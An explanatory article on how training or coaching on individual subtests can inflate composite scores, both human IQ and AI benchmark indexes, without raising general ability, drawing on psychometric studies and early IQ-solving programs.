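# How training on subtests raises composite intelligence scores without raising general ability

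## What a composite intelligence score measures, and how it can rise without general ability

An intelligence test usually consists of several short tests on different material, called subtests. A psychologist gives them all to the same person, scores each one separately and combines the results into one number, called a composite score. IQ is the best-known example. Researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) also publish composites, with benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule) as the subtests. Readers in both fields tend to take the composite as a measure of general ability, which would also show up on tasks the test leaves out, but a composite can also rise because the test-taker has improved only on the particular subtests.

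### Two composites

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is a typical IQ battery. Test-takers explain what words mean in the Vocabulary subtest, repeat strings of digits from memory in Digit Span, and copy patterns with coloured blocks in Block Design. The examiner adds up the subtest scores and compares the sum with the results of a norm sample, a large group of people whose scores the publisher used to set the scale. The scale puts the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15, so an IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above the average. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares the procedure to the scoring of a decathlon.

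The Intelligence Index is a composite score for language models from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories, each worth a quarter of the total.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase | Produces documents for long business projects | 15% |
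| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows across business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks on a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Completes scientific tasks on a command line | 15% |
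| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solves hard physics problems with checkable answers | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions, with credit for not guessing wrongly | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers 1,000 expert questions | 10% |

A subtest's weight is the amount by which the composite rises when that subtest's score rises by one point. At a weight of 15%, a model that gains 20 points on FrontierCode gains 3 on the Index, even if none of its other results change. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in Knowledge Work, 18.9 in Coding, 13.0 in Science and 31.7 in General, for an overall score of 26.0. That score is an average of results on a fixed scale and, unlike an IQ, does not place the model within a population. Artificial Analysis still presents the Index as a "helpful synthesis of overall language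 model intelligence", but cautions that it may not suit every use.

### Why psychologists read the total as general ability

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Marks in classics correlated .70 with marks in mathematics, and .66 even with the ability to tell musical pitches apart. (A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relation, and 1 means that they have a perfect positive one.) Psychologists have since found positive correlations among the tests in many other batteries. According to figures that the test publisher RIOT IQ gathered from test manuals, the ten subtests of the Stanford-Binet, fifth edition, correlate between .46 and .69 with one another, and those of the fourth Wechsler adult scale between .21 and .74. On the fifth Wechsler scale for children, the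 lowest correlation is .09, which is weak but still positive.

Spearman proposed that the tests correlate because they all draw on one ability, and he devised factor analysis to support this explanation. The method searches for a few unobserved variables that would account for a table of correlations. A single variable common to every subtest accounts for much of the correlation among the subtests. Psychologists call this variable the general factor, or g, and use it to define general ability as whatever is common to performance on many different cognitive tasks. A subtest's g-loading is the correlation between its scores and that factor. In a Scottish sample that took the revised Wechsler adult scale, the loadings ranged from .48 for Digit Symbol, a test of copying speed, to .83 for Vocabulary.

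A single general factor doesn't fully explain how subtests correlate, because some correlate with each other more strongly than their g-loadings predict. Many psychologists now arrange abilities in three levels, called the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy. General ability is at the top, broad abilities are in the middle, and narrow abilities, each covering a small family of tasks, are at the bottom. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, lists ten broad abilities, including fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge), short-term memory and visual processing. Patrick Kyllonen, writing for the OECD, counts roughly 8 to 10 broad factors and about 80 narrow ones. He also reports that the general factor explains 30 to 70% of the differences between people on any one test, so a single subtest is a rather poor measure of general ability.

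Researchers still disagree about what g is. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, argued that the same correlations could arise without a general factor. He later proposed that each test draws on its own sample of many small mental processes, and that these samples overlap. The practical case for using the total score doesn't depend on what g is. Robinson argues that on the ASVAB, the US military's aptitude battery, only the total predicts well how people will do later, and the nine subtest scores do little to distinguish different kinds of skill.

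### Two ways for a total to rise

A simple model shows why adding up works and how it can go wrong. A test-taker's result on one subtest has three parts:

subtest score = g-loading × g + specific skill + error

Specific skill is the part that helps on that subtest and not on others. Error covers luck and slips on the day. (The linear model that Hernández-Orallo takes from psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, is a close relative: a constant, plus a loading times an ability, plus error.) The composite is then:

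composite score = sum of (weight × subtest score)

The sum of subtest scores reflects g because a high g raises every score, while strengths and weaknesses in specific skills largely cancel over ten subtests. For example, someone with an unusually large vocabulary may be unusually slow at copying symbols. Chen recounts that the psychologist Edwin Boring relied on this cancelling when he held that summing the scores would bring out the common factor. Chen counts it among the premises of IQ testing and notes that the degree of cancelling varies with the test, its author and the people who take it.

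Suppose now that the same test-taker sits the battery twice, with some training in between. Leaving error aside, the change in the total is:

change in composite = (sum of weight × g-loading) × change in g + sum of (weight × change in specific skill)

Changes in specific skills cancel out in the second term only if some skills rise while others fall, and training is meant to raise them. Each subtest also adds to the total independently of the others, so a developer can raise the total by training on one subtest at a time. An observer who sees only the total can't tell which term changed.

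### The assumption about preparation

Interpreting a composite score as general ability assumes that the test-takers being compared have not prepared for the particular subtests, or have at least prepared about equally. Psychologists therefore keep test content secret from future test-takers. Hernández-Orallo observed in 2016 that AI researchers had only occasionally proposed doing the same. Some now keep their tests private, including Artificial Analysis, which runs AutomationBench-AA on a private set of 657 tasks.

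The assumption has served reasonably well for people for another reason besides secrecy. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that humans start out with roughly similar abilities, so a person who solves more problems at a given age has probably learned faster. A person's score therefore measures skill but also gives some information about their capacity to learn. Computer systems have no common starting point. A program may get a high score on its first day and never learn anything, so nobody can infer its rate of learning from its score without knowing where it started.

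Legg and Hutter (2007) write in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that an IQ test presupposes that the subject "is not simply a collection of specialised algorithms" for answering common IQ questions. They say this is obviously true of a human or even an ape, but may not be true of a computer. A 2024 article, *Defining Intelligence*, makes the same distinction in its terminology. It reserves the word "intelligence" for the capacity to complete novel goals, and describes the likely product of current AI training and testing as "artificial achievement or expertise".

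### Divide-and-conquer optimisation and contamination

Chen argues that scientists who judge a system only by its IQ score have an incentive to take a "divide-and-conquer approach" and train it on the individual subtests instead of on its ability to generalise. Chen adds that AI systems specialise far more readily than people do, so a machine is more likely than a person to get a high score with little general ability.

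Chen credits the point to Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, but the source matches it only loosely. Wang uses the phrase for a way of doing research in which people define intelligence as a collection of cognitive functions and work on each function separately, producing techniques that are hard to combine. In a separate passage, Wang warns that a system can be specially designed or trained for an IQ test "while being unable to do or learn anything else".

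Divide-and-conquer optimisation, as applied to composite scores, means raising the total by improving each subtest separately, without improving what the subtests are meant to have in common. It need not involve any cheating. The skills are real, and a model that has trained hard on command-line tasks does get better at command-line tasks. Nor does all training on subtests have this result. Practice on one task sometimes improves performance on tasks that nobody trained, which is known as transfer, and if the transfer is wide enough then it is fair to say that general ability has gone up as well. (For AI systems there is the further question of whether benchmark scores share a general factor in the first place.)

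Contamination is a different fault, in which the test's questions or answers reached the test-taker beforehand. For a language model, this usually means that they were somewhere in its training data. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) claims that the training data include many similar tests, along with the source material that test designers drew on, and that memorising these would be enough for a high score. Chen imagines two AI systems that take the same IQ test, only one of which has trained on related material. That system may score higher even if the other is better in other abilities. Training sets are now so large that it is very hard to tell how much they overlap with a given test.

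Hernández-Orallo distinguishes specialisation from contamination. Systems can specialise in a set of problems that is small and public, and the solutions may also be available in advance, so that developers can build them in. New questions of the same type help to tell the two apart, because a memorised score drops on them, while a specialised skill fails only when the type of task changes. Replacing the questions every year therefore remedies contamination but does much less about divide-and-conquer optimisation. The distinction is not sharp, since a model that has seen thousands of near-copies of one puzzle has done something between remembering and learning.

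### A worked example

To estimate how much specific training can change a total, we can model ten subtests, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a g-loading of 0.7, about the average for the Scottish sample above. For simplicity, we leave out the broad abilities and assume that everything in a subtest score apart from g is independent of the other subtests. Any two subtests then correlate 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, towards the lower end of the Stanford-Binet range.

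Let the composite be the plain mean of the ten. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, comes from ten variances of 1 and ninety covariances of 0.49:

(10 + 90 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.541

The composite has a variance of 0.541, so its standard deviation is 0.736. General ability (g) accounts for 0.49 of that variance, or 91%, compared with 49% for a single subtest. The composite correlates .95 with g, which makes it a very good measure of g for people who have not trained.

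Suppose someone trains for four of the ten subtests and raises the specific skill on each by one standard deviation of the subtest score. General ability does not change. The mean rises by 4/10 = 0.4. Dividing by 0.736 gives 0.54 standard deviations of the composite, or about 8 IQ points.

An observer who sees only the two totals and assumes no training will interpret them as scores from untrained test-takers, among whom a difference of 1 in the mean goes with an expected difference of 0.7/0.541 = 1.29 in g. The gain of 0.4 therefore looks like a rise in g of about 0.52 standard deviations. On an eleventh subtest of the same sort, the observer would expect a rise of 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.36, but the true rise would be zero.

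That last forecast follows from the correlations alone, since 0.4 × 0.49/0.541 is also 0.36. An observer who sided with Thomson and did not believe in g would therefore make the same mistake.

A rise in g large enough to add 0.4 to the mean would have raised each of the ten subtests by 0.4, and the eleventh as well. Here, four subtests rose by 1 and six did not change. The two cases have different subtest scores but the same composite.

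A longer battery reduces the gain only if a smaller share of the subtests is trained. With twenty subtests, the gain shrinks to about 4 IQ points if four are trained, but is back to about 8 if eight are. Training on all ten subtests of the original battery would raise the score by about 20 points. These figures assume that training on some subtests does not improve performance on the rest, and only experiments can show how nearly that holds for coached people.

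## What practice and coaching do to people's IQ scores

*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) cites estimates that as many as 25% to 50% of applicants in some job and education settings take an ability test more than once. Scores usually rise on the second attempt, and psychologists have spent decades studying whether ability rises too.

### Retests, practice and coaching

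Hausknecht and colleagues pooled 50 studies with 134,436 participants and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, or about 4 IQ points. A later meta-analysis by Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, covered 122 studies and 153,185 people who took the same kind of test up to four times. Scores stopped rising after the third sitting. Scores also rise when a job is at stake. In *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002) followed 4,726 candidates for law enforcement posts who retook identical tests, and found gains on both the second and third attempts.

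*Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) compiles effect sizes from several meta-analyses and large studies. The table also gives them in IQ points.

| What the test-takers did | Gain in standard deviations | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Took an alternate form of the test | 0.22 to 0.23 | about 3 |
| Took the identical test again | 0.37 to 0.42 | about 6 |
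| Practised on sample questions | 0.22 to 0.40 | 3 to 6 |
| Had coaching from an instructor | 0.33 to 0.64 | 5 to 10 |

Coaching includes practice questions, and the instructor adds only a little to the gain from practice alone. Explaining the test format alone makes people less anxious but hardly changes their scores. Using an alternate form protects less against practice gains than the table suggests. If its questions differ from the originals only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as on the identical test, so people must be carrying over a way of solving the questions and not just remembered answers.

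*Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Pallentin, Rummel and Danner, 2026) found much larger gains. Its 203 participants took the tests three times, and their overall scores rose by about 10 IQ points at each retest, with memory improving the most and creativity the least. Part of the difference may arise because Scharfen and colleagues averaged 786 outcomes on particular tests, whereas the 10 points are a gain on a composite, which varies less between people than its subtests do. In the worked example, an average subtest gain of 0.4 standard deviations came to about 8 IQ points on the total, but would be only 6 on a single subtest.

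### What people learn from taking a test

*Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* (Fehringer, 2023) lists three common explanations for retest gains. People may have improved in the ability itself, in which case the second score is as valid as the first. They may have learned skills that help only on this kind of test, which makes the second score less valid. Or they may have been unfamiliar with the materials the first time, so the first score was too low and the second is the better measure.

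The right explanation for retest gains seems to depend on the test. *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* (2005) reports that repeat test-takers gained half a standard deviation on a cognitive ability test and a third of a standard deviation on a knowledge test. On the knowledge test, the second score was more valid. But among people with the same test score, those who had passed on the first attempt later did better academically than those who had needed a second. That fits the idea that some of the retest gain was test-specific skill, but it doesn't prove it, because the earlier failure is itself evidence of lower ability.

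Sommer and Arendasy favour an account called the strategy refinement hypothesis. Test-takers know several ways to attack a type of problem, some better than others. When a question is fairly easy for them, they have enough attention left over to notice which method worked and how quickly. They gradually match their methods to the questions, and their score rises on that type of question. This would explain why gains build up over several sittings and then level off. It would also explain why people with high general ability tend to gain more, since they find more of the questions easy. (Pallentin and colleagues found no such link with initial ability in their sample.)

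Eye-tracking supports at least part of this account. Fehringer gave 141 people a spatial thinking test in which all the questions at each difficulty level called for the same strategy. Within each level, accuracy rose from the first question to the last, and people's gaze moved towards the relevant parts of the figure. Hayes and colleagues (2014) warn in *What does it take to show intelligence gains?* that scores on Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of abstract shapes, can rise through motivation, visual skill or strategy without any change in reasoning ability.

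### Correlating the gains with the g-loadings

If practice raised general ability, it should raise the subtests with high g-loadings the most. Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier used this prediction in their 2007 meta-analysis, *Score gains on g-loaded tests: No g*. Their technique, the method of correlated vectors, has four steps:

1. Estimate each subtest's g-loading by factor analysis.
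2. Measure the average gain on each subtest between the first and second sitting.
3. Divide each gain by the subtest's standard deviation, to put them all on one scale.
4. Correlate the list of gains with the list of loadings.

A strong positive correlation would suggest that g had risen. A negative one means that people gained most on the subtests that depend least on g. Estrada, Ferrer and colleagues (2015) report in *A general factor of intelligence fails to account for changes* that the meta-analysis covered 64 test-retest studies and found a perfect negative correlation. That figure was statistically corrected for sampling error and imperfect measurement, so the correlations in individual studies may have been far from perfect. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to the tests and unrelated to g.

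The conclusion is stronger than the method allows. Suppose practice raises specific skills on four subtests by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, with the largest gain on the subtest with the lowest g loading. The table shows the total gains both if g doesn't change and if it rises by 0.3 standard deviations.

| g-loading | Gain if g is unchanged | Gain if g rises by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
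| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Both columns of gains correlate at exactly −1 with the loadings. The correlation depends on the pattern of the gains, not their size, so it can't show whether g rose a little alongside a larger improvement in specific skills.

Psychometricians have found other faults. Arthur Jensen devised the method to study differences between ethnic groups, and most of the criticism concerns that use. *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores* (Wicherts, 2017) reviews work showing that the correlation can be high when g is not the main source of a difference, and low when it is the only source. In one demonstration, Wicherts compared two groups on the 60 questions of a Raven's test, but replaced the second group's answers with their responses to 60 questions about anger and anxiety, or about personality.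 The method still indicated that the groups differed in g.

That demonstration applied the method to single questions, where it is weakest, and te Nijenhuis and a co-author defended their approach. Wicherts replied in *This (method) is (not) fine* that meta-analytic corrections cannot fix the method.

### Whether a score still means the same thing

Critics of correlated vectors recommend testing for measurement invariance. A test is invariant if two people with the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols:

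P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

The groups being compared can be two populations, two generations, or the same people before and after practice. For the comparison to be valid, people of equal ability should get equal scores on average, whichever group they are in. If ability means g, coaching for one subtest violates this condition, because a coached person will outscore an uncoached person with the same g.

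To test for invariance, researchers fit one factor model to both groups and require more of its parameters to be equal at each step. They start with the loadings and then add the intercepts, which are the subtest scores expected of someone at a fixed level of the factor. The strictest version also requires equal leftover variance. If the model still fits with equal loadings and intercepts, a difference in the common factor is enough to explain the differences in average subtest scores. Otherwise, something else has changed as well.

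Dolan, Roorda and Wicherts (2004), in *Two failures of Spearman's hypothesis*, showed how much the choice of method matters by reanalysing a Dutch and a South African data set. Other researchers had found correlations between .42 and .87 in these data and attributed the group differences mainly to g. Invariance failed in both data sets, so it was impossible to determine what part g had played.

Estrada and colleagues applied the stricter test to practice. They gave 477 psychology students four intelligence tests and tested them again four weeks later. In between, 170 of the students practised memory tasks, 114 practised speed tasks and 193 did no practice. All three groups improved by the same amount, so the practice tasks added nothing to the effect of having taken the tests before.

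The intercepts changed over time, while the loadings stayed the same. Scores on a spatial test rose by more than 0.65 standard deviations in every group, while scores on an abstract reasoning test barely changed. Both tests had high loadings, so a rise in one common factor could not explain the difference.

One weakness of the design is that everyone answered the odd-numbered questions first and the even-numbered ones later. If the even half of the spatial test was easier, that alone would produce a gain in all three groups. The trial *Training on Working Memory and Inhibitory Control in Young Adults* avoided this problem by varying which half of a Raven's test people took first. A failed invariance test also does not rule out that g rose somewhat and that specific skills rose unevenly as well.

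Sommer and Arendasy report that studies of coaching usually do find invariance. They find it because they place a narrow, test-specific ability between the questions and g. Coaching raises that narrow ability, and the questions still measure it as they did before. The gain doesn't spread to the broader abilities or to g, and on this point the coaching studies agree with Estrada and colleagues.

### The Flynn effect

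Whole populations have also improved at IQ tests. James Flynn documented the rise systematically in 1984, and it is now called the Flynn effect. Pietschnig, Oberleiter and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of the g factor over time in Italian INVALSI data (2010-2022)*, cite an estimated global gain of about 30 IQ points between 1909 and 2013. Fluid intelligence rose by about 35 points and crystallised intelligence by about 25.

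More recent changes are less even. Studies of German-speaking samples from 1996 to 2018 found that scores rose for comprehension and knowledge, fell for working memory and stayed flat for processing speed. Gains have slowed in the United States and reversed in Denmark.

The rise in IQ scores across generations resembles a practice effect in some ways. Te Nijenhuis and van der Flier (2013), in *Is the Flynn effect on g?*, correlated the generational gains with g-loadings in 11 datasets covering 16,663 people, and estimated a true correlation of −.38. This correlation is much weaker than the one for retests and was estimated with the same disputed method.

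In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts and colleagues compared generations on five intelligence tests and found that measurement invariance did not hold. People from different generations with the same underlying abilities could therefore expect different scores on some subtests. So a 10-point rise in the average score is not good evidence of a 10-point rise in ability, though some of the rise may be real.

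Pietschnig and colleagues explain the puzzle by analogy with a decathlon. An athlete who trains hard at hurdling gets a higher total without improving at the shot put, and modern life may have trained successive generations in a similar way. They expected such specialisation to weaken the correlations between abilities, so they looked for a weaker common factor in 1.95 million mathematics and reading assessments of Italian schoolchildren. They found little overall change, though the factor tended to weaken among younger pupils but not among older ones. This is only weak evidence against the decathlon explanation, because if every athlete in a generation became equally faster over hurdles, the average total would rise without changing any correlation.

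Flynn accepted that the gains fail the invariance test but denied that this made them meaningless. In a passage that Estrada and colleagues quote, he imagines gains three times as large with the same uneven pattern, and asks "could we dismiss the enhancement of performance on so many cognitively complex tasks?" His objection is fair, because a generation that has become better at many kinds of abstract problem has gained something, even if that gain doesn't match the factor on which people within a generation differ. Estrada and colleagues suggest that the best evidence would be improved performance in real life, but said in 2015 that solid evidence of this was still lacking.

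### Working-memory training

Some psychologists have tried to train an ability that many tests draw on, instead of retesting or coaching people on a particular test. They usually choose working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. In the n-back task, people follow a sequence of items and respond whenever the current one matches the item n steps earlier. In the dual version, they follow two sequences at once.

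Training on a memory task produces near transfer if it improves performance on other memory tasks, and far transfer if it improves performance on dissimilar tasks, such as reasoning with abstract patterns. Only far transfer is broad enough to suggest a rise in general ability.

In 2008 Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues reported that people who trained on the dual n-back improved on tests of fluid intelligence. Many teams tried to repeat the result. Estrada and colleagues summarise two meta-analyses with different conclusions. Melby-Lervåg and Hulme (2012) found that short-term training could produce near transfer but not far transfer. Au and colleagues (2014) looked only at n-back training and found a gain of 0.24 standard deviations on fluid intelligence tests, or 3.6 IQ points.

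Defenders of the training, including Au and colleagues, argue that even a gain this small might matter in everyday life. But people gain about as much from taking an alternate form of a test, so a control group is needed to tell whether the training caused the gain. The studies also had only 3 to 30 participants, far too few to test whether the common factor had changed.

The best evidence for defenders of training may be a larger 2010 study by Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger, in which 204 adults practised twelve tests of working memory, episodic memory and perceptual speed over about a hundred days. The researchers modelled the abilities behind the scores and found reliable gains in those abilities, which they did not think better strategies or added knowledge could explain.

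Estrada and colleagues found no such gain with their 477 students, but the practice was light. Their "eighteen practice sessions" were six tasks on each of three days, a week apart. The result is evidence against a gain from quick training, but much weaker evidence about a hundred days of it. The evidence so far supports near transfer well, but far transfer is small at best and may be absent.

### How test developers protect the score

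The first defence is to keep test questions secret. Once questions leak, they become easier and separate strong test-takers from weak ones less well. Sommer and Arendasy say the test may also start to measure long-term memory. *Computer-Based Training and Repeated Test Performance* describes how secrecy has become harder to maintain because applicants share questions on online forums and companies sell test preparation.

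Developers also write parallel forms so that people who retake a test get new questions. These help most if the questions differ in the reasoning they require and not just in appearance. Computerised adaptive tests go further by choosing each question to suit the test-taker, usually so that they have an even chance of getting it right. Test-takers therefore see fewer easy questions, which should give them fewer opportunities to refine a strategy, and retest gains are smaller when the first test is adaptive. This protection fails if people have taken a conventional test first.

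The gain from retaking a test is smaller after a longer wait, but some of it remains even after several years. Some universities and companies have stopped trying to prevent preparation and offer everyone free practice materials. Test-takers are then about equally prepared again, and developers can make the questions harder to compensate for the higher scores.

These defences work fairly well because people can prepare only to a limited extent. Scores stop improving after about three sittings, and coaching takes each person hours for each type of question. Even if coaching raised scores on all ten subtests in the worked example by 0.64 standard deviations, the top of the range, the composite would rise by about 13 IQ points.

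None of these limits need apply to a machine. A developer can train a system on every subtest at once, for as long as the budget lasts, and then copy the result. Practice material needn't run out either, since Sommer and Arendasy review software, including language models, that can generate large numbers of new test questions. Test developers want this software so they can stay ahead of the people they test, but it would be just as useful for training a system to take the test.

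## Programs that pass IQ tests with a separate solver for each question type

A machine can do well on an IQ test without training. A programmer can read old tests, note which question types recur and write a separate routine for each. Hernández-Orallo calls this technique the "big switch". It is pure divide-and-conquer optimisation, because the routines don't need to have anything in common.

### How a big switch works

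The program goes through three steps with each question:

1. It identifies the question type, usually by searching the text for keywords.
2. It calls the routine that the programmer wrote for that type.
3. It returns the routine's answer, or guesses if there is no routine for the question.

The question "What is the next number in the sequence 7, 10, 13, 16?" contains the words "number" and "sequence", which mark it as a number series. The series routine subtracts each number from the one after it, finds a constant difference of 3 and returns 19. None of this code would help the program pick the odd one out of five animals.

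Suppose a test has equal numbers of ten question types, every question has four answer options, and every routine is always right. The program gets full marks on the types it has routines for and, by guessing, gets a quarter of the marks on the rest on average.

| Routines written | Expected score on the ten types | Expected score on an eleventh type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 25% |
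| 6 | 70% | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 25% |

The last column never changes, so the program's score on the known question types doesn't help predict its score on a new type, whereas an unprepared person's score would. The program's score comes entirely from specific skills and lucky guesses.

Real programs can show a little transfer between question types. A routine for number series also works on letter series once the program has converted each letter to its position in the alphabet. The score is also some evidence of the programmers' ability, since a team that has written ten good routines can probably write an eleventh. Hernández-Orallo makes a similar point about AI benchmarks in general, and suggests that the research team behind the chess computer Deep Blue, rather than the computer itself, defeated Garry Kasparov.

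### From ANALOGY to Psychometric AI

Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, one of the first programs to attempt intelligence-test questions, in 1963 as a graduate student at MIT. It answered questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these figures?" According to *Reasoning by Analogy*, a section of a book by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Evans wanted to refute the belief that machines could solve only precisely defined problems. In *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, Evans (1964) also wrote that he worked on such questions because people widely regard them as requiring considerable intelligence.

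In one example, figure A is a triangle with a rectangle inside it and a dot above. In figure B, the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. Figure C has a Z inside a larger shape, with a dot above. The first half of the program split each drawing into objects, identified relations such as "inside" and "above", and checked which objects had the same shape. The second half searched for rules that turned A into B, then loosened each rule just enough that it also turned C into exactly one of the answer figures. Here the rule is to remove the dot and move the inner object to the left of the outer one, so the answer has the Z to the left of the larger shape.

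ANALOGY could answer only one type of IQ test question, so it didn't have to choose between solvers. Its second half didn't use the geometric meaning of the relations, which made it more general in that respect than most later programs. But Evans had to write a description of every drawing by hand.

AI researchers then lost interest in such tests for about twenty years, according to *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, a 2016 survey by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues. Cognitive scientists took them up again in the 1980s and 1990s, mainly to model how people solve the questions.

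Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, proposed that the whole field of AI aim to build systems that perform at least solidly on all established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability. They called this approach Psychometric AI, and it covered tests of creativity and mechanical ability as well as IQ tests.

They insisted on breadth because of an old complaint that a machine would need special preparation for each task on an IQ test. They accepted that this complaint ruled out a test made up only of geometric analogies, but thought it did not apply to a broad battery such as the Wechsler adult scale. The scale's Comprehension subtest, for example, might ask why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic.

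Bringsjord and Schimanski were working through the Wechsler scale one subtest at a time with a robot called PERI. PERI had mastered Block Design, solving each puzzle in under a second of computing time and then assembling the blocks with its gripper. They had moved on to Picture Arrangement, in which people put jumbled pictures in order to tell a story.

They openly defended this approach, calling "divide and conquer" a prudent strategy that Psychometric AI enforces automatically. They also expected that a system able to pass the established tests would, as a side effect, be capable of much else. But whether it would be depends on how it passes. PERI's method worked on a whole class of block puzzles, not just the ones in the test, but it was no use for putting pictures in order.

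### A short program with a nearly average IQ

In the same year, *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, by Sanghi and Dowe (2003) of Monash University in Australia, described a program that got a respectable score with only about 960 lines of Perl code. It was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work, according to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*.

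Sanghi and Dowe looked through a range of IQ tests and listed the common question types. They wrote routines for only a few:

- **Number and letter series.** The program found the next item by checking for common patterns, such as a constant difference, a constant ratio or a Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. It could also solve hybrids such as 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each number is the sum of the previous two plus 2.
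- **Missing parts of words.** The program searched a list of 25,143 words for letters that would complete two or more words at once. For "wi..nt", which asks for two letters that end one word and begin another, one solution is "re", giving "wire" and "rent".

They sketched methods for most of the other types but had not programmed them. These were series with a gap in the middle, number matrices, directions, comparisons, codes, odd-one-out questions and pictures. (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later counted gaps in the middle among the types the program handled, but the 2003 paper lists them as unfinished.)

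The program also had a lot of human help. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions into a form it could read, for example changing "wi..nt" to "2-wi-nt". When they could not enter a question, they gave the program 1/n of a mark, where n was the number of answer options, because that is the average score from guessing.

| Test | Program's IQ | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 | 100 |
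| Eysenck Tests 1 to 8 | 107.5, 107.5, 101, 103.25, 107.5, 95, 112.5, 110 | 90–110 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| I.Q. Test from Norway | 60 | 100 |
| Average of all twelve | 96.27 | 92–108 |

The average of 96.27 makes the program look more consistent than it was. Eight of the twelve tests were by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and the program did well on nearly all of them. With the five sources weighted equally, the average falls to about 83. The other four tests came from websites, so the results are weak evidence of how the program would have done on a professional battery.

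Sanghi and Dowe wrote that such a program should ideally not depend on the particular test, and that it would be abnormal to score over 120 on one test and under 50 on another. Their own program's scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, a gap of more than three and a half standard deviations. It did well on mathematics and logic tests and badly on language and general knowledge tests. They also expected it to fail any test that avoided the usual question types because it could not identify the questions, though they noted that a person would understand most of them.

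Hernández-Orallo later wrote that Sanghi and Dowe had made it unequivocally clear that the program was not intelligent. In their paper, they were more guarded. They accepted that some readers might call the program intelligent, and offered another conclusion, that IQ tests are fairly easy to automate because giving one takes little intelligence. The examiner only reads out a list of questions with known answers. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge questions a person and a machine by text and tries to tell which is which. Sanghi and Dowe thought this game was much harder for a program to pass because the judge can follow up on earlier answers.

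The program was also a setback for the C-test, which has better theoretical foundations. Hernández-Orallo and a colleague devised this set of letter series in the late 1990s. The difficulty of each series depends roughly on the length of the shortest program that could generate it. A harder example is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where two series alternate and the next letter is g. People's C-test scores correlated strongly with their IQ scores, yet Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that the Perl program could do slightly better than people on the C-test.

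A test developer can't prevent this by choosing subtests with high g-loadings. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that completing a series has a very high g-loading in people, but a simple program can do it. Reading distorted letters probably has a very low g-loading, but it was hard for computers of the time. The loadings come from human scores, so they may not hold for machines.

### Detterman's challenge

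In February 2011, IBM's Watson program won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, responded with a challenge to AI researchers in *A challenge to Watson* (2011), offering to put together a new battery of tests that would give a computer an actual IQ score.

The challenge had two levels. At the lower level, programmers could supply data and add algorithms after the fact. At the higher level, they had to provide all the algorithms in advance. According to Hernández-Orallo, the difference is whether the programmers have seen the types of test beforehand. Detterman said that only a computer that passed the higher level "could be said to be truly intelligent", and doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

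A program with a separate solver for each question type can pass the lower level of the challenge if its programmers work hard enough, but it should fail the higher one. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that Sanghi and Dowe had in effect taken up the challenge eight years earlier. They conceded that the Perl program might qualify only for the lower level, but said it could pass tests it had not seen before. It could, but those tests contained many familiar question types, and the higher level requires unfamiliar ones.

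They also argued that IQ tests were the wrong instrument for machines, and several of their reasons would still apply if a system passed the higher level. One is that examiners would be tempted to choose tasks that machines currently do badly, and would have to change the battery each time programmers caught up. Websites have the same problem with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors must read to prove they are human. A battery chosen this way would be good at telling people from machines, but not necessarily at measuring intelligence.

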